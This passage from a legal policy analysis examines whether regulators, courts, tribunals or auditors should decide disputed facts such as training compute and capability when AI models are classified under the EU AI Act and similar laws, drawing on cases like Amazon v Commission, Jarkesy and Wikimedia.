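Australia's High Court went further in *Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000). A waste company wanted to expand a treatment plant in South Australia. If the plant was a "special industry", roughly one likely to harm or offend its neighbours with things like fumes or smells, the planning commission could not approve the expansion without the local council's agreement. The commission decided the plant was not a special industry. The High Court held that the trial judge had been right to decide the question independently, although judges could give weight to the commission's view. A court can therefore decide for itself even facts that aren't numerical and that people can reasonably disagree about, such as whether a smell is offensive.

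### Is training compute such a fact?

The compute threshold looks much like age in the *Croydon* case. A model either took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or it did not. The count may be uncertain, but so was the age of an asylum seeker without a birth certificate. Because a count above the threshold triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities, a regulator that overcounts could impose duties and a burden of proof that the legislature never intended for that model.

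The opposing argument is that the figure starts an inquiry instead of deciding it. Developers can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold under Annex XIII, so the Commission's overall power does not depend on the count. The EU legislature also gave the Commission technical staff, investigative powers and a procedure for classification. If judges heard all the evidence again, a developer could hold back its best logs for court, and both sides would pay for a second set of experts.

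How closely a court re-examines the compute figure should depend on which decision the developer challenges. If the Commission designates a model because the developer failed to notify it, the figure is essential to the decision, and a court should be satisfied that it is right. In a decision under Annex XIII, compute is only one piece of evidence, so a mistake in the count might not matter if the rest of the evidence was strong enough.

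EU judges already check whether the facts are accurate, although EU law has no separate doctrine of jurisdictional facts. In practice, they must decide how much new evidence to hear. In the American states, the argument for courts making their own findings is stronger in one respect, because the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is part of the definition of a frontier model and developers cannot rebut it. Still, New York and Illinois let an agency hold a hearing before it imposes the daily fine. Their courts would probably apply the ordinary standards of review unless a company persuaded them that the legislature wanted judges to decide who is covered.

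### Is systemic risk?

Deciding whether a model poses systemic risk is more like deciding whether a child is in need, because someone has to judge which harms are foreseeable, how likely they are and how many people they could affect. A judge who disagreed with the Commission would be substituting their own judgement for the Commission's, usually with less technical help. The Commission can also reconsider as it learns more about the technology, while a court has to decide the case in front of it.

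A developer could reply by citing *Enfield*, where the Australian judges did not leave the question of offensive smells to the planning commission, even though it too involves judgement. The heavier duties are also expensive, and the regulator that finds the risk also enforces them, so independent judges might be more trustworthy. But a trial judge can hear from neighbours and experts about an existing plant, whereas the evidence about a new model may consist mainly of forecasts. On balance, a court should not have to decide afresh whether a model poses systemic risk.

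A court would still decide what the AI Act's terms mean. Amazon challenged its designation as a very large online platform by arguing that online marketplaces could not create systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system. *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026) explains that the General Court looked instead at risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. The AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk, but a court could settle its meaning in the same way before leaving the Commission to apply it.

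A court can re-examine a finding of high-impact capability less fully than a finding about compute, but more fully than one about systemic risk. A test score is a fact that judges can verify, but choosing the tests, and the score that counts as matching the best models, is a technical judgement.

### The duties apply during the dispute

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that notifies the Commission but argues that its model poses no systemic risk must still comply with its duties while it waits for a decision. This applies even if the developer turns out to be right, and the guidelines provide no compensation for the cost of complying.

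Going to court does not suspend the duties either. The law presumes that a decision of an EU institution is lawful until a court annuls it, as the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023) explains. A judge can make an exception if the company meets three conditions:

- It has at least one serious argument that the decision is unlawful.
- It would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.
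- Its interest in a suspension outweighs the interest in applying the decision immediately.

### Amazon's attempt to suspend its duties

The Commission designated Amazon's online store as a very large online platform on 25 April 2023. Amazon sued on 5 July and asked the court the next day to suspend two duties. One required it to offer customers recommendations not based on profiling. The other required it to keep a public archive of the advertisements on its site, with details such as who paid for them, how long they ran and how many people they reached.

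Amazon said that the first duty would cost it between $500 million and $3.8 billion in lost business. The president of the General Court was not persuaded, reasoning that the loss was uncertain because Amazon could explain the benefits of personalised recommendations to its customers. Amazon's estimate also undermined its claim that the loss could not be calculated, and the company could seek damages if it won the main case.

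The advertising archive was different because disclosing secrets to competitors cannot be undone. The president suspended Amazon's duty to publish the archive but still required Amazon to compile it. The Commission appealed, arguing among other things that it had not had the chance to answer a long submission from Amazon.

In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice of the European Union lifted the suspension in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe*. The vice-president accepted that Amazon was likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm, but found that the public interest outweighed it. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and the company had not shown that publication would threaten its survival or long-term development. A suspension could delay the law's aims for several years and would let Amazon follow easier rules than other very large platforms.

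| Date | Stage | Recommendations without profiling | Public advertising archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2023 | Temporary order | Suspended | Suspended |
| 27 September 2023 | General Court's decision on suspension | Duty applies | Amazon must compile it but not publish it |
| 27 March 2024 | Decision on appeal | Duty applies | Duty applies |
| 19 November 2025 | General Court's judgment in the main case | Duty applies | Duty applies |

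Amazon also lost the main case, 28 months after it sued. It had challenged the law behind the designation, not the user count, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2026) explains. The General Court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business but considered the interference justified. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025), the legislature had not made a "manifest error" in treating platforms with more than 45 million users as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer that challenged the 10²⁵ threshold itself, rather than the count for its model, would probably face the same lenient test.

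Amazon and the Commission have both appealed. *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission argues that the judges should not have let Amazon use its own case to challenge some of the law's provisions. If the Commission succeeds, an AI developer might be able to challenge the rule that puts its model in the class, but not every duty that follows. The Court of Justice had apparently not decided either appeal by early December 2026.

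### Would an AI developer do better?

A developer that disputed its compute count would probably meet the first condition. It only has to raise a serious disagreement that the judge cannot resolve quickly, and a dispute over the treatment of synthetic data would qualify. Irreparable harm is much harder to show. The cost of testing a model or hiring security staff is an ordinary financial loss, for which a company can usually seek damages. Handing confidential files to the Commission is less harmful than publishing them, because officials have to keep them secret.

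A small company might have a better case if the duties would bankrupt it before the final judgment. It would need accounts to prove this, and a start-up with a rich parent company would struggle because the judge would also consider the resources of its corporate group.

Even a developer that proved irreparable harm could lose when the judge balanced the interests. In Amazon's case, the danger to the public was fairly general, but the judge still gave it more weight than the loss of commercial secrets. The Commission would have a stronger argument if a model might help people carry out cyberattacks. The balance could favour the developer if its count was barely above the threshold, early tests found nothing worrying and the company might otherwise close.

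The developer of a widely used chatbot may face this test under both laws. Steve Peers, a law professor, writes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. OpenAI would therefore have to meet the same three conditions for a court to suspend the resulting duties.

### When the Commission wants to act before it has decided

Under Article 5(3) of the 2026 implementing regulation, the European Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, and it can keep a model off the market. It needs a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

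A high compute figure would not meet these conditions on its own, because training a large model is legal. The developer's failure to notify the Commission could be the infringement, but it would not be evidence of danger. The Commission would also need evidence of a serious risk, such as test results showing that the model can break into hospital networks. The compute figure could also matter if the suspected breach was of a duty that applies only to models with systemic risk, such as the duty to keep them secure, because the Commission would then have to find, at least provisionally, that the model belonged to that class.

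Competition law suggests that a provisional finding can rest on less than full proof. In *La Cinq* (1992), the EU court held that the Commission was wrong to require near-certainty before considering interim measures. A developer might therefore have to withdraw a model on evidence too weak to support a fine.

The developer could question whether the Commission had the power to write this procedure into an implementing regulation. The regulation relies in particular on two provisions of the AI Act that allow detailed rules for evaluations and fining proceedings, but neither mentions interim measures. The Commission can point to Article 93 of the Act, which already lets it request a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A court could fairly be asked whether that extends to an urgent order before the Commission has established a breach, particularly since the Commission lost the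 TikTok fee case for using the wrong legal form.

The regulation does not set a maximum duration for interim measures. The 21-day minimum for a reply does not apply to them, so a developer might get less than 21 days to reply. It would still have the right to be heard, and it could ask the General Court to suspend the order. Amazon obtained its first, temporary suspension 22 days after applying. Three weeks off the market could do lasting damage to a company with only one model, though a company with several might be able to bear it.

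### Deadlines and fines while a case continues

A developer cannot use a long lawsuit to escape an EU fine. The time limits for imposing a fine stop running while "the decision of the Commission" is before the EU courts, and the overall ten-year limit grows by the same amount. If a case took 28 months, the Commission could have up to 12 years and 4 months. The regulation does not specify which decision this covers. A lawsuit about the fine clearly counts, but a developer could argue that a lawsuit about the designation does not.

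Under the American state laws, too, asking a court to decide whether a company is covered does not postpone its duties. Courts in New York and Illinois can pause an agency's decision during a challenge, but only if the company asks and gives good reasons. New York's fine of $1,000 a day would total about $868,000 over a case as long as Amazon's. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could afford that, but it would be cheaper to file a disclosure statement and dispute coverage separately.

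South Korean law has a similar rule. A company can sue to cancel an order from the ministry but must obey the order in the meantime unless a court suspends it to prevent harm that would be hard to repair.

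## Should a regulator, a tribunal or a court find the facts first?

A regulator is probably the best body to make the first finding on both compute and capability, because it can demand a developer's records and compare them with other developers'. It is worse at finding its own mistakes, so a court, a specialist tribunal or outside experts could check its work.

| | Regulator, with court review | Court decides first | Regulator, with merits appeal to a tribunal | Auditors or expert panel |
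|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Permanent technical staff | Experts hired for each case | Members chosen for their knowledge | Potentially the deepest |
| Access to secret data | Can demand it | Only once a case or inquiry begins | Has the regulator's file and can ask for more | Depends on a contract or statute |
| Speed | Months, sometimes years | Often years | Adds months or years | Quick if already inside the company |
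| Independence | From the developer, but not from its own case | From both sides | From both sides | Weak if the developer chooses and pays |
| Correcting errors | The court sends the case back | Appeal, mainly on law | The tribunal can replace the finding | The regulator can ignore advice, but not a binding finding |
| Public accountability | Answers to elected politicians | Public hearings and judgments | Public hearings and judgments | Little, unless reports are published |

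### What a regulator does well

The fact-finder needs the legal power to obtain the developer's records, and it needs engineers who can read them. A regulator can have both permanently, while a court has to rely on subpoenas and on experts hired for the case.

A regulator also sees records from many developers. If one company claims 22% utilisation on a type of cluster where five others reached about 40%, officials who have read all six sets of logs will know to ask why. A judge would learn of the difference only if one of the parties had the rivals' figures, which are usually secret.

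The third advantage is speed, since a regulator can act before release and without waiting for anyone to sue. But agencies can be slow. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) notified two phone companies of suspected privacy breaches in 2020 and did not issue its final orders until 2024.

*Legal Considerations* finds a similar trade-off between agencies and legislatures. An agency can build more expertise and update a definition faster, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. One sensible compromise is for the legislature to set the threshold and the agency to write the detailed counting rules.

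The main complaint about regulators is that they judge cases they have investigated themselves. Officials who have spent six months arguing that a model used 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP may be slow to accept a log that lowers the total to 9.8 × 10²⁴. Courts have generally tolerated this. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that an agency can both investigate and decide unless there is actual bias or a serious risk of it. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a €6 million fine by Italy's competition authority because judges could fully re-examine the case afterwards.

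Later review by a court offers less protection against an official's preconceptions when the dispute is about a model's capability, because courts defer more to the regulator on that question and preconceptions can do the most damage there. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving the decision to staff who took no part in the investigation.

### Will there be too many models?

Even a fair and expert regulator needs enough staff. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. About 30 publicly available models had passed it by April 2025. Kumar and Manning projected the total computing power available for AI, estimated how much would go into training released models, and divided that among models of different sizes using patterns from 2017 to 2023.

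The forecast's range is a 90% confidence interval, but the number of models the European Commission has to supervise could fall outside it. The forecast uses a database of notable models, so it may miss some smaller ones, and it leaves out modified versions of existing models. On the other hand, it includes models that their developers will never offer in the EU. The earlier forecast by Erben and colleagues was even less certain.

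Both forecasts are hard to check against 2026 because the Commission has not published its list of models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median forecast averages about 37 new models a year between April 2025 and the end of 2028, with fewer in the early years. Tens of models within months would be at least that fast, but the report is too vague to show which end of the range is more likely.

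If the AI Office kept the 40 AI safety staff it had before its enforcement powers took effect, there would be about four models per staff member by the end of 2028 on the median forecast, and nearly eight at the top of the range. In April 2025 there was less than one model per staff member. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the number of models may not build enough capacity to enforce their rules.

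Few of these models are likely to cause a dispute about the compute count. Kumar and Manning find that developers as a group spend roughly ten times as much compute on models that are ten times larger, which implies similar numbers of models at each scale. Their median forecast for models above 10²⁶ FLOP is 81, leaving about 84 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If those are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 10 will be less than 30% above the lower threshold. There may be a similar number just below it. If each of these 20 models took three officials four months to investigate, the total would be 20 person-years of work, spread over several years. The AI Office could probably manage that. Assessing capability is a bigger staffing problem, because every model in the class needs some attention and the tests have to keep changing.

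The Commission could reduce the load by raising the threshold. Experts and EU governments have urged it to update the figure, but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to doing so.

Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet it through 2028. This would give a regulator a steady workload, but it would be harder to establish whether a model was covered, because a developer would need to know how much compute its biggest rival had used and would have no right to see the rival's records.

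### Letting a court decide first

Supporters of a court can argue that the body making the finding should have no stake in the result, because putting a developer in the stricter class may cost it millions of dollars. A judge has no enforcement record to protect. Each side can question the other's experts in public, and the judge explains in the judgment why one expert was more convincing. California's law works roughly this way.

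Judges rarely know how to read a training log, but they can appoint a neutral expert who does. In *Ex parte Peterson*, a dispute about coal deliveries that reached the US Supreme Court in 1920, the trial judge had similarly appointed an auditor to examine the accounts and report on the facts before a jury heard the case.

Timing is a harder problem, because courts can't rule until someone brings a case, and by then the model may have been on sale for a year. A developer that benefits from the uncertainty has no reason to ask for a ruling earlier. Courts are therefore better suited to deciding whether a company should be punished than which companies a regulator should be watching now.

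### When an American company can insist on a jury

In the United States, the choice between an agency and a court is partly constitutional. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in civil suits "at common law" where more than $20 is at stake. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this right extended to George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined for fraud after a hearing before its own judge.

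The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the penalty was the most important factor. Civil penalties are meant to punish, and historically courts with juries imposed monetary punishments. Securities fraud also closely resembled common-law fraud. The justices recognised an exception for "public rights", which has let agencies decide matters such as immigration, patents and public benefits without a jury, but said that courts must apply it with care. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

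Two years later, the Court limited the harm from its earlier decision. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their argument by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026).

The difference was that the companies never had to pay the FCC. If a company ignores an FCC penalty order, it owes no interest or extra penalty, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. To get the money, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which gives the FCC's findings no weight. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, could collect Jarkesy's penalty from his wages or tax refund without a jury ever deciding whether he had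 committed fraud.

An agency's findings can still carry weight in the later trial. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Meeker* (1915), a dispute about railway charges in which an agency's report counted as *prima facie* evidence, enough to prove a fact unless the other side answered it. The auditor's report in the coal case had the same status. Congress could therefore let a federal AI agency calculate a model's training compute and give its figure some weight in court, provided that a jury made the final decision before the developer paid a penalty.

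The drawback is that the agency would often depend on the Justice Department to sue, and the department might decide that a case about a few per cent of compute was not worth its time. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let an agency bring its own lawsuits instead. Another option is to let each company choose between a hearing at the agency and a trial, since a person can waive the right to a jury.

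### Does the jury right cover a classification without a penalty?

A developer would probably have no Seventh Amendment right to a jury if a federal agency could put it in the stricter class but could not fine it. The amendment covers disputes about money, and the Supreme Court rejected phone companies' argument that harm to their reputations was enough to give them a jury.

The Court's reasoning that the FCC's orders settled nothing would not help the agency, though, because a classification would oblige the developer to test its model and report serious incidents. The agency would have to argue that the amendment does not apply because no money is at stake, or that the classification falls under the public rights exception, whose limits the Court has never fully defined.

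The same question would arise if the developer ignored its duties and the government sought a penalty. Suppose the agency had found that the model used 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations. If the jury had to accept that figure, the agency alone would have decided the most important fact in the case, which is close to what *Jarkesy* forbids. Congress could avoid this by letting the developer contest the count again at trial. The jury might then find that the model was below the threshold while the agency still treated it as above. That would be awkward, but the agency could reconsider its classification after the verdict.

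The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so neither ruling governs the daily fines in New York and Illinois. Both states' constitutions also guarantee jury trials, and a company could ask their courts to follow *Jarkesy*.

### Two British tribunals

A specialist tribunal combines a judge's independence with some of a regulator's expertise. The United Kingdom has given two tribunals a role in classifying technology companies, but neither hears a merits appeal against the classification.

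The first is the Competition Appeal Tribunal, where a lawyer or judge normally sits with two members who know about fields such as economics, accounting and business. Under a 2024 law on digital markets, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status", which can subject it to special conduct rules. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance, and its group must have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A company can ask the tribunal to review the decision, but under the principles of judicial review the tribunal decides whether the authority acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, not whether it would have reached the same conclusion. Parliament allowed appeals on the merits only against penalties.

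This treats turnover, which accountants can count, the same way as market power, which requires judgement. The depth of the review depends on whether the company has to pay a penalty. That protects companies from unfair fines, but it doesn't help a company with a good argument about its accounts and no fine to appeal.

The second is the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals about the register of large online services kept by Ofcom, the communications regulator. It also applies judicial review principles, and it can cancel Ofcom's decision but has to send the case back for a new one. Unlike Amazon in the EU, a service that appeals against being put on the register does not have to comply with the extra duties until the appeal is over.

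### Wikipedia and Ofcom's register

The Online Safety Act 2023 puts the heaviest duties on "Category 1" services. These duties include letting users filter out people who have not verified their identity. Under regulations made in February 2025, a service is in Category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK and a system that recommends content. The threshold falls to 7 million if users can also forward or share content.

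The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, challenged the regulations. Johnson (2025) dismissed the claim in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, but his judgment shows how many questions a simple threshold can raise. About 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month. This figure is an estimate because people can read the site without logging in, one person may have several devices, some visitors are bots, and private networks can hide a visitor's country. These problems are unlikely to matter because the total is well above 7 million.

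The outcome depends on whether Wikipedia has a recommendation system and a sharing function. The New Pages Feed, a tool that sorts new articles for volunteers to check and that most readers never see, may count as a recommendation system. Even with an accurate head count, Ofcom would have to decide whether the tool recommends content within the meaning of the regulations, and whether volunteers who moderate the site are users at all.

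Wikimedia had told Ofcom that it was not a Category 1 service, but in court it said it probably was, because it needed to show that the regulations affected it. Neither side asked the judge to settle the point. He thought it sensible to let Ofcom decide first, and refused to hear the human rights arguments until it was clear that the duties applied. A court could also tell an AI developer to wait if it challenges a threshold before anyone has classified its model.

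The judgment came less than six months after the regulations, so a court can be quick. But nobody had challenged Wikimedia's evidence, and the judge did not have to resolve a dispute about numbers. The case still delayed part of the regulatory process. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that Ofcom had intended to publish its register that summer.

Johnson also observed that Ofcom has no discretion once it has interpreted the regulations properly, because a service either meets the conditions or it does not. This seems much like the question of the asylum seekers' ages in the *Croydon* case. A service could therefore argue that the Upper Tribunal should work out a disputed user count for itself, even though it is meant to apply judicial review principles. An AI developer could make the same argument about training compute if Parliament adopted a similar scheme for AI.

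Fewer than 20 services are likely to be in Category 1. The judge accepted that Parliament could have let Ofcom decide so few cases individually, instead of using fixed thresholds that may catch harmless services. Kumar and Manning's figures suggest that individual decisions would also be possible for the most advanced AI models, at least for a few years. But Parliament chose fixed thresholds, which, unlike case-by-case decisions, give companies a chance to work out their status in advance.

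### What a merits appeal would add

The Competition Appeal Tribunal does hear merits appeals in ordinary competition cases. In 2016 the UK's competition authority fined Pfizer and Flynn, two drug companies, for charging the National Health Service too much for an epilepsy drug. In 2018 the tribunal set aside the finding that the prices were unlawful. The authority decided against the companies again in 2022, and in 2024 the tribunal found mistakes in that decision too, but this time it had heard enough evidence to decide for itself that the companies had broken the law.

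A merits appeal ended the drug case, whereas the EU's General Court could only have annulled the second decision and left the authority to make a third. A merits appeal could help an AI developer in the same way, because the tribunal could itself find that a model had used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.03 × 10²⁵. But the drug case took eight years, and several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time.

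Merits appeals can also weaken the first decision. If a developer knows that a tribunal will hear everything again, it may save its best logs and experts for the appeal. The tribunal can discourage this by refusing evidence that the developer could reasonably have given the regulator. It could also limit evidence to the disputed inputs. If the two sides agree on the number of chips and the hours they ran, the tribunal would need evidence only about utilisation.

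The EU already has a model for such a body. Companies can appeal some decisions of the European Chemicals Agency to its Board of Appeal, which has legal and technical members and can make the decision itself or send the case back to the agency. An appeal suspends the agency's decision. The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency, so the EU would have to pass a law to create a similar board for AI. Finding members who understand frontier training and have no recent ties to the companies may be harder than drafting that law.

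### Auditors and officials inside the company

All three designs so far rely on someone asking the developer for evidence, but an auditor can already be inside the company when the training run starts. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposes regular outside audits of frontier developers, in which auditors would have secure access to information that the public can't see. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's short external tests, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

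An auditor who could read the cluster's logs and choose which days to check would probably find most mistakes in a compute count without access to the model. Capability tests require much deeper access, including to a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.

The usual worry is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. AI audits differ in many ways, but a compute threshold gives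 companies the same reason to want a reported figure just below it. Random assignment would be harder with only a few qualified firms, but central payment and rechecking would still be possible.

Registration is a weaker safeguard. California's AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain AI audits. The agency would publish the list and take complaints about misconduct. This would make bad auditors easier to trace, but enrolment doesn't prove that an auditor is competent or independent.

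Governments could also place their own staff inside frontier laboratories. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed doing this with EU safety teams. Officials on site could watch utilisation during a training run instead of reconstructing it a year later, and the company would not be paying them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each one stays, so that they don't become too close to the operators. The EU could use the same rule. It might need to change the AI Act first, because the European Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 do not explicitly include a permanent presence. Most of the laboratories are outside the EU, so the plan would probably also need their consent or that of their host governments.

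A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. As Martino Lena points out, the company may have made either decision in good faith, but a regulator should not have to rely on that.

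Letting an audit inform an official decision is safer than letting it replace one. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that a European institution could not hand broad discretionary powers to private bodies. Calculating a compute total with fixed rules involves little discretion, so an EU law could perhaps make an auditor's figure binding unless someone appealed. Deciding whether a model is among the most capable involves much more discretion, and a private firm doesn't answer to voters if it decides badly. Neither does an expert panel, even if its members are more independent.

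### A borderline compute dispute

A law could combine these designs by sending countable facts and judgements to different bodies. For compute, an auditor could read the logs, the regulator could adopt the figure or explain why it disagreed, and a tribunal could hear a merits appeal limited to the disputed inputs. A court would decide questions about what the law counts.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example calculated its 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training by assuming that its chips ran at 38% of their peak speed. The European Commission thinks they ran at 40%, which would make it 9.9 × 10²⁴. Both sides accept that fine-tuning took another 4 × 10²³ and private synthetic data 5 × 10²³, but the developer denies that the synthetic data count. The total depends on both disagreements:

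| Utilisation | Synthetic data left out | Synthetic data included |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 9.8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold | 1.03 × 10²⁵, above |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁵, above | 1.08 × 10²⁵, above |

An auditor with access to the cluster's logs could probably determine its utilisation in a few weeks. If it was 40%, the model is above the threshold however a court would rule on synthetic data, so no ruling is needed. If it was 38%, that ruling decides the case, and the court can start from agreed figures. A court that began with the law could spend two years on the synthetic data question before learning from the logs that the case didn't depend on it.

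This arrangement would fail if the logs were missing, because the auditor would have to choose a plausible percentage instead of reading it from them. In that case the auditor should report a range, and the regulator should use the burden and standard of proof to decide what follows from it. An American statute could make the auditor's report *prima facie* evidence in a later penalty trial, as the coal auditor's report was.

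### A capability dispute

Suppose the Commission wants to designate a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, because it seems as good at hacking as the best models. Given 100 hacking tasks, the model completes 45, fails 25 and refuses to attempt 30. The best models complete 70 to 80 of the same tasks when nothing makes them refuse.

The developer counts the refusals as failures and reports 45%. The Commission counts them as successes, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and gets 75%. Leaving them out gives 64%. An auditor could confirm all three percentages, and the two sides would still disagree about how to count the refusals.

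An expert panel is more useful here, because it can design a better test. It could ask for a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. If that version completes 66 tasks, most of the factual dispute is settled, and 45% and 75% both look misleading. The regulator should then decide whether 66 is close enough to 70, because it can consider the model's other abilities and the effect on future cases, and because elected politicians can hold it responsible. If it disagrees with the panel, it should have to explain why.

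A merits appeal would add less here than it does for compute, because the tribunal would have no logs it could use to prove the regulator wrong. It would only be substituting its own judgement of how close is close enough. A court could still check that the Commission had scored every model by the same rules and had dealt with the panel's advice.

The Commission could also prevent some of these arguments by learning about scoring choices before it needs to classify a model. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make judgement calls, such as how to count a refusal or when to stop testing. Developers would have to say what they chose at each point, but the Office would not tell them what to choose. In the hacking example, the Commission would then have known that the developer's 45% included 30 refusals.

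Dividing the work between the tribunal and the regulator creates disputes over which body decides what. A developer that wants a merits appeal has a reason to present a judgement as a countable fact, for instance by pointing to the number of successful hacking tasks. The statute should therefore list the facts that go to the tribunal, such as compute, revenue and registered users, and leave everything else to the regulator. It should also require the developer to keep reporting incidents while its case moves between them, because otherwise each handover would give it more time outside the rules.
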